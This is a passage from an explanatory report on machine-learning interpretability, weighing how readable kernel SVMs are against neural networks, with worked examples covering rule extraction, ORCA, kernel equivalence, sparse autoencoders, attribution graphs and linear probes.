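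The boundary depends on the kernel as well as on the support vectors and alphas. With the narrower kernel exp(−10(x − z)²), the alphas (0.667, 1.333 and 0.667) and the constant (−0.333) are almost the same as before. But the positive region shrinks to between 1.63 and 2.37, so an input of 1.3 changes class.

### Support vectors as explanations

People who call kernel SVMs interpretable often point out that these models decide by comparing a new input with known examples. Dahlin, Kalagarla and colleagues (2020), in *Designing Interpretable Approximations to Deep Reinforcement Learning*, say that one can explain a decision by each support vector's contribution, meaning its similarity to the input. *Can neural networks extrapolate?* (2022) similarly calls the Gaussian kernel interpretable because the training examples closest to an input are responsible for the model's response.

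This explanation fails for the input x = 1. The positive example at 2 adds 0.50 to the score, the negative example at 0 subtracts 0.25, and the example at 4 contributes almost nothing. The constant then subtracts 0.34, so the SVM classifies the input as negative. Someone who saw only the examples' contributions would conclude that it is positive.

A support vector's contribution also differs from its influence on the model. Removing the example at 0 and retraining the SVM raises the score at x = 1 from −0.09 to 0.37. This change of 0.46 is almost twice the removed example's contribution because retraining also changes the other alphas and the constant.

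Support vectors are boundary cases, so they can be poor illustrations of their class. When the classes overlap, training examples on the wrong side of the boundary get the largest alpha allowed, C. A doctor who asks why an SVM classified a tumour as malignant might want to see a typical malignant tumour, but the support vectors would be borderline tumours and some that the SVM misclassifies.

An SVM can also have far too many support vectors for a person to examine. Dahlin and colleagues trained Gaussian-kernel SVMs to imitate a neural network that drives a simulated racing car, using about 3,660 video frames from three tracks. The SVM kept 28% of the frames as support vectors with C = 10, 70% with C = 1 and 99% with C = 0.1. The SVMs with C = 10 and C = 1 matched the network's choices perfectly on frames held back from training. But even the smallest SVM compares each new frame with about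 1,000 training frames. At 96 by 96 pixels each, those training frames contain more than 9 million numbers, while the network has fewer than 140,000 parameters.

The kernel's measure of similarity may not match what people consider similar, either. A Gaussian kernel compares two images pixel by pixel, so two pictures of the same bend can get a low similarity score if one is shifted slightly. In medical data, recording age in months instead of years multiplies its part of the squared distance by 144, so the most "similar" patients may simply be those of nearly the same age.

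A list of contributions, including the constant, could still be a good explanation of a kernel SVM with a dozen support vectors and a measure of similarity that experts accept. Wetzel and colleagues' claim that people can still understand the influence of individual data points is reasonable for such a model, but not for the racing SVMs.

### Extracting rules

In the 2000s, many researchers considered SVMs black boxes and built methods to explain them, often borrowing from earlier work on neural networks. In *Eclectic Rule-Extraction from Support Vector Machines*, Barakat and Diederich (2005) wrote that SVMs, like neural networks, have an "inherent inability to explain" how they reach a result.

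To remedy this, they turned the SVM into if-then rules. They took the support vectors, replaced the original labels with the SVM's predictions, and trained a decision tree on the result. They then read the rules from the tree. Fidelity in the table is the share of test patients for whom the rules and the SVM give the same prediction.

| Data set | Support vectors | Rules | SVM accuracy | Rule accuracy | Fidelity |
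|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hepatitis | 15 | 1 | 83% | 85% | 96% |
| Diabetes | 85 | 3 | 95% | 93% | 92% |
| Heart disease | 87 | 2 | 74% | 82.5% | 88% |
| Breast cancer | 19 | 3 | 83% | 82% | 91% |

Three rules or fewer are easy to read, but the heart disease rules were more accurate than the SVM, so they must sometimes have disagreed with it. They gave a different answer for about nine of the 77 test patients, and they don't explain what the SVM did for those patients. The single hepatitis rule is less impressive than it looks, because always choosing the more common class would have been right for 48 of the 59 training patients (81%).

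Barakat and Diederich also report that linear SVMs gave the best results in all four experiments. Their diabetes model therefore had only eight weights and a constant, which they could have printed. Other researchers of the period wrote methods for converting linear SVMs into rules, and they too called those SVMs black boxes.

Rules aren't always simpler than the formula they replace. The two-point linear SVM from the beginning of the report classifies an input as positive when p + q is greater than 2. A rule such as "p is over 1 and q is over 1" describes a rectangle, and approximating a sloping boundary takes many rectangles. If both features range from 0 to 2, that one rule covers half of the positive region. Three non-overlapping rules can cover three quarters of it, and seven can cover seven eighths. A doctor may still prefer the rules because they require no arithmetic, but they are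 longer and less exact than the formula.

The case for rules is stronger when the SVM has a curved boundary. *Comprehensible credit scoring models using rule extraction from support vector machines* (2007) describes SVMs as "rather incomprehensible for humans", which matters in lending because regulators recommend models that people can understand. It compares several extraction methods, including Trepan and G-REX from neural network research, on artificial, medical and credit data. The extracted rules lost only a small percentage in performance. Methods like these need only the model's predictions, so we can't infer much from their success about whether an SVM is easier to understand than a neural network.

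### Nomograms

Another approach was to draw the SVM as a nomogram, a chart with one scale for each feature. The reader finds a patient's value on each scale and adds up the points marked next to those values.

A linear SVM can always be drawn this way, and so can a kernel SVM whose kernel is a sum of separate kernels, one for each feature. Such an SVM is a generalized additive model. The three-point SVM is the simplest case, with one curve.

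An ordinary Gaussian kernel on two features doesn't have this form, because it multiplies the similarity in p by the similarity in q. The effect of changing p therefore depends on q, which separate scales for p and q can't show.

### Explanation vectors

*How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues, 2009) identifies which features mattered for a single input, rather than describing the whole model. Its explanation vector is the gradient of the predicted probability, which lists how fast the probability changes as each feature increases. A large positive entry means that a small increase in that feature would make the positive class much more likely.

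One of their examples resembles the three points on a line, but uses real data. They trained a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the labels of the most similar training examples, to tell one species of iris from two others. The explanation vectors showed that one of the other two species has smaller petals than the first, and the other has larger petals. A single weight on petal size would have to be positive to separate the first species from one of them and negative to separate it from the other.

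The gradient of an SVM's score, the obvious substitute for the gradient of the probability, can point away from the positive region. In the three-point example, the slope at x = −1 is −0.50, so the score rises as x falls, but the positive region is to the right. Moving left raises the score only because the input gets farther from the negative example at 0, and the score levels off at −0.34 without ever becoming positive.

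Baehrens and colleagues get around this by training a second classifier to imitate the SVM. It estimates the probability of a class from the share of nearby examples that belong to that class. With the three points above, this probability rises as x increases from −1, as it should. But the second classifier's boundary is at x = 1.00 and the SVM's is at 1.06, so between these values it explains a classification that the SVM doesn't make. More points labelled by the SVM would narrow this gap, though Baehrens and colleagues warn that imitating a classifier needs care when there are many features.

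### Rewriting an SVM as a neural network

*Fast and Accurate Explanations of Distance-Based Classifiers by Uncovering Latent Explanatory Structures* (Bley, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2025) fixes the wrong-way slope without using an imitation. It rewrites a Gaussian-kernel SVM as a neural network with exactly the same decision boundary. The first layer has one linear unit for each pair of support vectors from opposite classes, and each unit indicates which of the two is closer to the input. Two more layers combine these comparisons with smooth versions of the maximum and the minimum.

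The result is equivalent to comparing logarithms. For the three-point SVM, with its kernel width of 1, the new score is:

g(x) = log(positive similarity) − log(negative similarity + 0.342)

Each similarity here includes the alphas. The old and new scores are both positive exactly when the first quantity in brackets is larger than the second. But the new score rises from −23.6 to −8.2 to −3.7 as x goes from −3 to −1 to 0, so its slope points towards the positive region.

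Bley and colleagues then apply layer-wise relevance propagation, which explains a neural network's output by passing it back through the layers and dividing it among the features. This takes about as much computation as running the SVM twice. To test the method, they removed features in order of their supposed importance and checked how soon the classification changed. It did better on this test than common methods that treat the model as a black box.

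Kernel SVMs became easier to explain when researchers wrote them as neural networks, which counts against ranking them as much more interpretable than neural networks. But the resulting network has an unusually simple structure, and its units come from known training examples.

Other recent methods try to recover a linear interpretation. *Interpretable Kernels* (2025) re-expresses a kernel model in terms of its original features, and reports what share of the model's penalty term this approximation accounts for. That share is useful because a linear interpretation can miss everything the model does. For example, the three-point SVM is symmetrical around x = 2, so the best straight line through its scores from x = 0 to x = 4 is flat.

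Many users add a general-purpose explanation method to the SVM. *Statistical Crime Linkage* (2025), a review of methods that police could use to link crimes, rates SVMs "moderately Explainable" when combined with Shapley values. That rating depends as much on the Shapley values as on the SVM.

### ORCA

A more exact approach is to expand the kernel and find out which of its terms the SVM uses. The quadratic-kernel SVM from earlier in the report has the score (p + q)²/8 − 1, and its boundary is flat in the three new features p², √2·pq and q². Its weights on these features are 0.125, 0.177 and 0.125. The square of the middle weight is half the sum of the squared weights, so by this measure half of the model is an interaction between p and q, and the other half is the separate effects of p and q.

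*Structural interpretability in SVMs with truncated orthogonal polynomial kernels* (Soto-Larrosa, Torrado and Huertas, 2026) turns this bookkeeping into a general method called ORCA. It works for kernels built from a finite set of orthogonal polynomials, such as Legendre, Chebyshev or Jacobi polynomials. These are standard families of curves chosen so that no curve duplicates part of another. The kernel for several features is the product of the kernels for each one. ORCA doesn't cover the ordinary Gaussian kernel, which creates infinitely many new features.

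ORCA calculates each term's weight in the expansion by multiplying the term's value at each support vector by that vector's alpha and label, then adding up the results. The squared weights add up to ‖w‖², the quantity that SVM training keeps small, so each term has an exact share of the total. With six features and polynomials up to degree 5, there are 46,656 terms, too many to read one by one, so ORCA groups them by which features they involve, how many features interact, and their degree.

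Soto-Larrosa and colleagues trained SVMs with the same kernel and C on four artificial problems with two features. They chose the test examples so that every SVM was exactly 90% accurate.

| How the labels were made | Share from single features | Share from interaction |
|---|---|---|
| Two straight-line effects | 81.4% | 18.6% |
| One curved and one straight-line effect | 99.6% | 0.5% |
| Separate effects and an interaction | 73.7% | 26.3% |
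| Interaction only | 0.2% | 99.8% |

The second and fourth SVMs both have curved boundaries and rely mainly on terms of degree 2, but only the second can be interpreted one feature at a time. A list of support vectors wouldn't make this difference obvious.

In the first problem, interactions account for almost a fifth of the model, although the rule that produced the labels has none. Soto-Larrosa and colleagues accept this, because ORCA describes the fitted SVM and not the process that produced the data. The shares also depend on the choice of polynomials. When the researchers trained five SVMs with different polynomials on the same two interlocking spirals, accuracy stayed between 97% and 99%, but the share from interactions ranged from 70% to 87%.

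The way the polynomials are constructed also limits the shares. Each share measures how much a group of terms varies over a standard distribution of inputs in which the features are independent, which for Legendre polynomials is the uniform distribution. In hospital data, where age and blood pressure rise together, the same terms could matter much more or much less.

### Kernels chosen for their meaning

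The strongest evidence for readable kernel SVMs comes from physics, where researchers can build a kernel from quantities they already understand. In the simplest case, Ponte and Melko recovered the squared magnetization. They also found that a kernel's failure can be informative. In one of their models, the lowest-energy states obey a rule about groups of four neighbouring spins, and no polynomial kernel below degree 4 could identify them.

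Greitemann, Liu and Pollet (2018), in *Probing hidden spin order with interpretable machine learning*, designed a kernel for more complicated kinds of magnetic order, in which the spins are arrows that can point in any direction. Ordinary magnetic measurements cannot detect some of these orders. For each of the two samples it compares, the kernel computes a list of products of several spin components, averaged over the material. It then squares the dot product of the two lists.

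Because these lists are finite and explicit, the support vectors can be added together, as in a linear SVM:

C(μ, ν) = Σ αᵢ yᵢ φμ(xᵢ) φν(xᵢ)

Here φμ and φν are two entries in the list of products, and C(μ, ν) is the SVM's weight on that pair. These coefficients form one table that replaces thousands of support vectors, and the physicist looks for a pattern in it.

For an order with tetrahedral symmetry, products of one or two spin components gave only noise. With products of three, clear blocks appeared in the table, and the team could write down the known formula for this order from their positions. The pattern was visible with as few as 300 training samples. The hardest case had icosahedral symmetry and needed products of six components. Its formula contains the golden ratio, 1.61803, and the team recovered 1.61784 from the SVM.

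Theorists already knew the answers to these tests, but in *Revealing the Phase Diagram of Kitaev Materials by Machine Learning*, Liu, Sadoune and colleagues (2020) applied the method to a model of magnetic materials whose phases were still in dispute. They simulated the model at 1,250 combinations of interaction and magnetic field strength and trained a classifier for every pair of combinations, 780,625 in all. The constant terms in these classifiers showed which combinations belonged to the same phase. They then trained new SVMs to distinguish the phases, read the formulas from the coefficients, and checked by simulation that the formulas worked. The results included two previously unknown kinds of order, whose magnetic pattern repeats every eighteen spins.

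Experts can therefore learn something new from a kernel SVM, in a form they can write down. But these physicists knew that the answer was likely to be a polynomial in the spins, could simulate as much data as they needed, and could test the formula independently. A bank has no comparable theory of which polynomial in income and debt should predict default.

*Machine Learning for Medicine Must Be Interpretable, Shareable, Reproducible and Accountable* (2025) describes a weaker version of the same idea, in which a model uses several kernels, each designed from prior knowledge, for example one for each type of data. Training gives each kernel a weight, which indicates how much that kernel helps the prediction. A doctor could learn from the weights that the model relies more on genetic data than on scans, but not which genes matter or how.

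### Neural networks as kernel machines

If comparing inputs with stored examples were enough to make a model interpretable, neural networks would qualify too. Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, proves that a network trained by gradient descent in very small steps can be written in nearly the same form as a kernel SVM:

y(x) = Σ aᵢ K(x, xᵢ) + b

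Gradient descent is the standard way to train a network. At each step, it changes every parameter slightly in the direction that most reduces the error on the training examples. The proof follows what this does to the output for a new input x:

1. Each training example pushes the parameters along its own gradient, the list of how fast the network's output for that example changes with each parameter.
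2. This push changes the output for x by an amount proportional to the dot product of the gradients for x and for the training example. The dot product is called the tangent kernel. It is large when the same parameter changes affect both outputs in the same way.
3. Adding up these changes over the whole of training gives the final output. K is the sum of the tangent kernels along the way, which Domingos calls the path kernel. The constant b is the output of the untrained network.

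For a linear model, the gradient is the input, so K is essentially the ordinary dot product. A network's gradient also depends on its parameters. For example, in the network y = v·max(0, ux), where u is positive, the tangent kernel for two positive inputs x and z is (u² + v²)xz. If training moves both u and v from 1 to 2, the similarity of x and z rises from 2xz to 8xz. A negative input has zero similarity to every input, including itself.

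Theorists had already studied the tangent kernel to understand training. In the limit of infinitely wide networks, the kernel stays fixed during training, so the networks behave much more like ordinary kernel methods. *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models* (2023) gives an exact kernel form for real networks trained as classifiers in the usual way, without requiring infinitely small training steps.

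Domingos thinks this result "greatly ameliorates" the lack of interpretability in deep networks, because their weights are a combination of the training examples. People can learn something from it about networks in general, and it identifies the measure of similarity that a given network uses. But as an explanation of a particular decision, it has the same problems as the support vectors, only worse.

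An SVM leaves out every example with an alpha of zero, but the sum in Domingos's formula can include the whole training set. An SVM also has one alpha for each example, whereas Domingos notes that his aᵢ depend on x, so a training example can have a different weight for every new input. Computing his kernel requires a record of the parameters throughout training. For a network with a million parameters trained on 50,000 examples, comparing one input with every example takes 50 billion multiplications for each recorded step.

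The similarities can also be strange. Domingos points out that the path kernel can treat inputs as similar even when they are far apart, such as the peaks of a wave. He sees this as a strength because it helps networks learn complicated functions. *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning* (2024) finds that the kernels of real networks have "non-intuitive properties" and suggests that these may explain why networks fail on some unusual inputs.

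Few people would call a large network interpretable just because it can be rewritten as a weighted sum of similarities. The same standard should apply to SVMs, so the kernel form alone doesn't make them readable. Greitemann and colleagues could read theirs because the kernel compared physically meaningful quantities and the support vectors reduced to a table with a simple pattern. The racing SVMs had the same general formula, but reading them would have meant making sense of a thousand video frames.

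## How far neural networks can be read

People can read some neural networks without difficulty. This one has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, which are each 0 or 1, and two hidden units:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

output = h₁ − 2h₂

| x₁ | x₂ | h₁ | h₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The output is 1 when exactly one of the inputs is on. h₁ counts the inputs that are on. When both are on, h₂ is 1 and the final sum subtracts 2 from the count; otherwise h₂ is 0. Anyone can carry out the calculation and say what each part does, so the network is simulatable and decomposable.

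A linear SVM on x₁ and x₂ can't do this task. For any linear score f, the sums f(1, 0) + f(0, 1) and f(0, 0) + f(1, 1) both equal w₁ + w₂ + 2b. A correct classifier would need the first sum to be positive and the second to be negative.

### Hidden units or an extra feature

An analyst can solve the problem by giving the linear model a third feature, the product x₁x₂. The formula x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂ then produces the same four outputs as the network and is a little shorter than the network's formula. Training a linear SVM on the three features leads to the one best set of weights, whereas training the network can stop at a worse set.

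But the analyst has to know that the product matters. With 30 features, there are 435 products of two features and 4,060 products of three. A quadratic-kernel SVM automatically includes every product of two features. On these four examples, it learns the score 2(x₁ − x₂)² − 1, which is positive exactly when the inputs differ.

With the product added, the linear model also loses one of its main attractions, which is that each weight gives the effect of its input in every case. The weight on x₁ is 1, but raising x₁ from 0 to 1 increases the score by 1 only if x₂ is 0, and lowers it by 1 if x₂ is 1. The effect of x₁ depends on x₂ in the network too, and in any other model that gets all four cases right. Networks are hard to understand partly because people use them for tasks in which no input has a constant effect.

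The outputs don't reveal how a network works inside. The formula max(0, x₁ − x₂) + max(0, x₂ − x₁) describes another network with the same four outputs, but instead of counting, one of its units detects x₁ without x₂ and the other detects x₂ without x₁. A person must look at the weights to tell which of the two networks they have.

### Why size defeats this kind of reading

Nobody could go through a large language model one unit at a time like this. There are too many units, or neurons, and a typical neuron seems to be polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated things. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual explanation, which is called superposition. A model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so the concepts can't each have their own neuron.

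Three concepts and two neurons are enough to show how this could work. Suppose the presence of each concept produces these activations:

- Concept A: (1, 0)
- Concept B: (−0.5, 0.87)
- Concept C: (−0.5, −0.87)

The first neuron's activation is high for A and low for B and C. The second neuron's activation is high for B, low for C and zero for A. Neither neuron has a simple label, but their activations together identify the concept, as long as only one concept is present at a time.

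*Sparse Transformer* (2026) gives an idea of how much mixing can occur in a network trained on ordinary text. Its language model has many neurons but lets only a few be active at once, which pushes each one to specialize. When the researchers trained an ordinary dense layer to imitate a specialized one, each neuron in the copy mixed about 150 of the specialized neurons.

Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers misread the evidence for superposition. One famous neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of a report in MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now thinks it responded to a V shape that both have. Almost no neurons in the last layer of the same model were easy to interpret, but 99–100% were after changes to the architecture that helped the deep layers learn. The model's size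 and training data stayed the same.

Cammarata's preliminary estimate is that about 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B, a modern language model, have one main job, counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of the neurons it studied. The 90% figure depends on how one treats weak activations and what counts as one job. For example, Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", and sees this as one growing job.

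*Media Monitor* also includes several researchers' replies. Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center thinks people can explain less than 0.01% of what goes on inside the best models. These figures don't necessarily conflict, because labelling a neuron is much easier than explaining what it contributes. Someone who had correctly labelled a million neurons would still have to work out how they combine to produce an answer, and Cammarata accepts that how much combinations matter is an open question.

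Some separate evidence supports studying neurons directly. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) cites work that traced how a model makes verbs agree with their subjects. That work found circuits of plain neurons that were about as small and accurate as circuits built with sparse autoencoders, the main tool for undoing superposition.

### A network that adds on a circle

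Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out a trained network's algorithm from its weights and activations. One of their most complete successes involves a one-layer transformer, a small version of the architecture behind language models. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained it to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113, so 100 + 20 gives 7. A linear classifier with one yes/no feature for each possible value of each number can't learn this, because it can only add separate contributions from the two numbers.

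The network places the numbers around a circle, like the hours on a clock, and adds them by rotation:

1. It turns each number a into an angle of 360° × k × a/113, where k is a fixed whole number, and represents the angle by its sine and cosine.
2. It combines the sines and cosines of the two numbers to get those of their sum, using identities such as cos(u + v) = cos u cos v − sin u sin v.
3. It scores each possible answer c by the cosine of the difference between the angle of the sum and the angle of c. For the right answer, the difference is a whole number of turns, so the cosine is 1.

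With a single value of k, the right answer would score barely higher than some wrong ones. With k = 14, an answer that is 8 too high differs by only 3° from a whole number of turns and scores 0.998, while the right answer scores 1. The network therefore adds up the scores for k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five had equal weight, the right answer would score 5 and the answer that is 8 too high would score 1.4.

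Nanda and colleagues found that a formula with just these five cosines explains 95% of the variation in the network's scores for all possible answers. Of the 512 neurons in the main hidden layer, 433 closely follow a simple formula with a single value of k. When the researchers replaced these neurons' activations with that formula's values, the network's accuracy didn't change.

Deleting any one of the five frequencies from the network's scores greatly increased its error, while deleting everything except the five reduced the error by 70%. The unexplained remainder was therefore mostly noise, and the explanation covers almost everything that helps the network get the right answer.

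The network first memorized its training examples, and its accuracy on new pairs rose only after about 10,000 passes through the data. By tracking the five frequencies identified in the explanation, Nanda and colleagues found that the general algorithm began to form after about 1,400 passes, which they could not have learned from accuracy alone.

*Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) finds the same kind of algorithm in a different architecture and confirms, by changing the weights, that the frequencies matter. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) explains how two-layer networks learn this algorithm. Several frequencies compete within each neuron, and which one dominates depends on the random starting weights. This gives researchers part of a theory of what training will produce, which is progress towards algorithmic transparency, but only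 for this task.

Modular addition is an unusually favorable task for interpreting a network because mathematicians understand it completely, the network does nothing else, and the researchers could test every possible input. Even so, Nanda and colleagues say the analysis took a lot of manual work.

### Sparse autoencoders

For language models, researchers need a way to find meaningful parts without knowing the answer in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to separate the concepts mixed together in the first network's activations. Its hidden units are usually called features in this field, or sometimes latents, a name that avoids confusion with a model's inputs. Write h for the list of activations at one point in the language model:

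a = max(0, Eh + c)

ĥ = Da + d

Here a lists the activations of the latents, and ĥ is the autoencoder's reconstruction of h from them. Training fits E, c, D and d. A basic version minimizes ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ aᵢ. The first term penalizes reconstruction error, and the second penalizes active latents so that only a few are active for any one input. The analyst chooses λ to balance the two.

In the example with three concepts and two neurons, a sparse autoencoder could have three latents, one for each concept's direction. If only A is present, the three directions give readings of 1, −0.5 and −0.5. Replacing negative numbers with zero leaves (1, 0, 0), so only A's latent is active, and the autoencoder can reconstruct the activations exactly. If A and B are both present, the latents are (0.5, 0.5, 0). The right latents are active, but the reconstructed activations are half as large as the real ones.

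Such errors are serious in real models. In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024), Bushnaq estimated the effect of replacing a language model's activations at one layer with the autoencoder's reconstruction. The model usually predicted the next word only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Studying how latents in several layers interact requires several autoencoders, which can reduce performance further.

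A latent can also have a convincing label without being part of how the model works. Researchers usually label a latent by reading the texts that activate it most strongly. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) says that increasing or suppressing the activation should also change the model's behaviour in the way the label predicts. *Sparse Transformer* cautions that the latents may be artifacts of the method instead of real units of the model's computation. Its specialized neurons are meant partly to give researchers known units for checking autoencoders.

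Laboratories have drawn different conclusions from the mixed results. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) cites a March 2025 update in which Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported negative results on practical tasks and gave research on sparse autoencoders lower priority. *Methodological disaster zone* points out that sparse autoencoders do worse than simple baselines on AxBench, a test of how well methods detect and control concepts in a language model. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (June 2026) still describes them as a valuable tool. They may well be more useful for suggesting what to look for than for measuring or controlling a concept already chosen.

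### Attribution graphs

A list of concepts doesn't explain how a model gets from one to another. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, developed attribution graphs to trace these steps for a single prompt. They used transcoders, which are similar to sparse autoencoders but learn to imitate what a layer does instead of reconstructing its activations. The method works as follows:

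1. Train a transcoder to replace the layers that process each position in the text separately. Its latents can contribute to every later layer.
2. Run it on a prompt and add an error term wherever it differs from the real model, so that the final outputs match exactly.
3. Hold the attention patterns fixed. These determine which earlier positions the model takes information from.
4. Calculate how much each active latent contributes to each later one, which is its activation multiplied by a weight.
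5. Remove the latents and connections that have little influence on the answer.

The third step makes the input to each latent a sum of contributions, as in a linear classifier. But the weights in this sum hold only for that prompt, whereas a linear SVM's weights hold for every input.

Lindsey and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial language model from 2024. The model completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The graph showed latents for Dallas activating latents for Texas, which combined with latents for "capital" to promote the answer. It also showed a more direct path from Dallas to Austin.

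The researchers tested this by changing activations in the real model. Suppressing the Dallas latents weakened the Texas latents and led the model to name other state capitals. Replacing the Texas latents with the California latents from a similar prompt about Oakland changed the answer to "Sacramento". This is much better evidence than a plausible diagram, because a model that had only memorized the link between Dallas and Austin would not be expected to answer "Sacramento" after this change.

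Most of the model's behaviour remains unexplained, though. Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even then the graphs captured only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. They chose the published examples from these successes.

Ameisen and colleagues also measured how well the transcoder reproduces the model's predictions without error terms. Their largest transcoder for an 18-layer model, with 10 million latents, predicted the same next token (a word or part of one) as the model on 50% of test prompts. The test was fairly hard because it excluded prompts on which the model was wrong or more than 80% confident. In one representative graph, about 61% of the influence on the answer came from the words of the prompt through the latents, and the rest came from error terms that nobody can interpret.

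As a broader check, they switched off latents in the 18-layer model and compared the effects on later latents with the graph's predictions. The rankings of predicted and actual effects had a correlation of 0.72. But when they changed something in both the model and its replacement, the differences between the two grew from layer to layer, so short steps in a graph are more trustworthy than long chains.

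Several other groups have rebuilt the method. Researchers from Anthropic, EleutherAI, Goodfire, Google DeepMind and Decode report on Neuronpedia, a website for interpretability tools, that versions of the method for small open models reproduce many of the original findings. They also found that error terms often block the important paths. A graph shows how a model calculates 57 + 39, but not how it adds two numbers in general.

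Transcoders can also break up a pattern that is easier to understand whole. There is evidence that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them with trigonometry, much like the small network that adds on a circle. But attribution graphs of addition show something like a lookup table, with separate latents for different combinations of digits. Someone who relied on the graphs alone could correctly explain many individual sums and miss the simple rule behind them.

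The original graphs also don't show why a model attends to one word rather than another. A later extension in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread adds these attention calculations, but the researchers say many questions about them remain open.

### Linear probes

Much of the practical work of reading neural networks uses the same simple models that people contrast with them. A linear probe is a linear classifier, such as a linear SVM or logistic regression, trained on a network's activations. To test whether a language model represents the truth of a statement, for example, a researcher could collect the model's activations for true and false statements and train a probe to tell them apart. Neuronpedia's contributors describe probes as a way to test a specific hypothesis, whereas researchers can use sparse autoencoders to find hypotheses that nobody has thought of. Researchers have used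 probes to find representations of honesty, places and times, and the positions of game pieces.

Probes have held up well against sparse autoencoders. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) reviews experiments that used each method to classify texts. Some found an advantage for classifiers trained on an autoencoder's latents, but that advantage can depend on which probes they are compared with. In a 2025 study of the language model Gemma 2 9B by Kantamneni and colleagues, classifiers using latents pooled over the whole text seemed to do better than ordinary probes, but the gap shrank when the probes also used the whole text.

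According to the survey, this may not explain every disagreement between studies, because the studies also use different latents and classifiers. Still, anyone who already has labelled examples of a concept should try a probe before training an autoencoder with millions of latents.

A successful probe shows that information is present in the activations, but the network may not use it. Suppose the two-unit network from the beginning of this discussion had a third unit, h₃ = x₁, with a weight of 0 in the final sum. A probe could read x₁ from the hidden layer with perfect accuracy, but changing h₃ would never change the output. Without h₃, no probe could recover x₁, because the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) produce the same activations in the other two units.

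To find out whether the network uses the information, a researcher has to change the activations and see what happens to the output, as with the Texas latents. This requires care because a direction that predicts one concept may also carry others. Since a probe is a linear model with many correlated features, its weights don't show which neurons carry the signal.

A failed probe doesn't show that the information is absent. For example, the inputs x₁ and x₂ determine whether exactly one of them is on, but a linear probe trained on them can't detect this.

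Probes can also fail on new combinations of familiar concepts, which is the subject of *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026). For example, in the network with three concepts and two neurons, a linear SVM trained to detect A from examples with one concept each will place its boundary where the first neuron's activation is 0.25. When all three concepts are present, their activations sum to (0, 0), so the probe misses A.

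### Networks built to be readable

Researchers can restrict a neural network's design before training so that people can read part of it. A neural additive model is a generalized additive model in which a small neural network computes each feature's curve. It is decomposable at the level of the curves, and if it has only a few features, a person can simulate it by reading values off charts. Unlike a linear SVM, it is not guaranteed to have a single best solution, and correlated features can make its curves ambiguous.

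Neural additive models, like other generalized additive models, can't represent interactions between inputs. If each input is 0 or 1, the model uses only two points on each input's curve, so it is no more flexible than a linear classifier. It therefore can't compute whether exactly one of two inputs is on, although an ordinary network with two hidden units can.

A concept bottleneck network first estimates concepts that people have named, then bases its prediction on them. Given a chest scan, it might estimate the probability of fluid in the lungs and of an enlarged heart, then use a linear classifier to turn these estimates into a diagnosis. A doctor can follow the last step and correct an estimate that looks wrong. But a deep network still produces the estimates, so the model as a whole isn't simulatable, and it is decomposable only from the concepts onwards.

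In *Aligned explanations in neural networks*, Lobet and Chiaromonte (2026) are sceptical of models that learn their own concepts, because people have to name those concepts and may disagree about the names. A linear formula helps little if nobody knows what its inputs mean.

Xu, Negri and Roth (2025), in *NIMO*, keep the original features and let a neural network adjust their weights. They first rescale every feature to have an average of 0. The model is:

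f(x) = β₀ + Σ xⱼβⱼ(1 + gⱼ)

The correction gⱼ comes from a network that takes every feature except xⱼ as input, and it is 0 when those features are all average. So at the average input, a small increase in xⱼ changes the output at a rate of βⱼ, as in a linear model.

This weight can be a poor guide to what happens elsewhere. Xu and colleagues tested the model on artificial data generated by a formula with three features:

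y = 3x₁(1 + tanh(10x₂)) − 3x₂(1 + sin(−2x₁)) + 0·x₃

The function tanh rises from −1 to 1. NIMO recovered the weights 3, −3 and 0, and correctly left out x₃. At the average input, y rises at a rate of 3 as x₁ increases, but the rate is about 9 if x₂ is 0.5 and about −3 if x₂ is −0.5. A doctor who knew only the weight of x₁ would get the direction of its effect wrong for some patients.

Xu and colleagues acknowledge that effects at the average can be misleading for highly nonlinear functions, but argue that NIMO's separate linear part avoids the problem. It doesn't when there are no data near the average. If the two inputs of the "exactly one" task are coded as −1 and 1, with all four combinations equally common, each input averages 0, but no example has an input of 0. A NIMO model can then give the same correct outputs with a weight of either 1 or −1 on x₁, because the corrections compensate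 for the change in weight. NIMO is decomposable in a limited sense, since each weight has an exact meaning at one point. It isn't simulatable, because a person would have to run the correction network for any other input.

Under the general definition that Lobet and Chiaromonte propose, a model is readable if its prediction is a simple combination of features that people can interpret and coefficients that the model produces for each input. A linear SVM with meaningful features meets this definition, with the same coefficients for every input. In their PiNet design, a neural network produces a coefficient for each pixel of an image. The model then multiplies each pixel by its coefficient and adds up the results, so the explanation is a step in the calculation rather than a later reconstruction.

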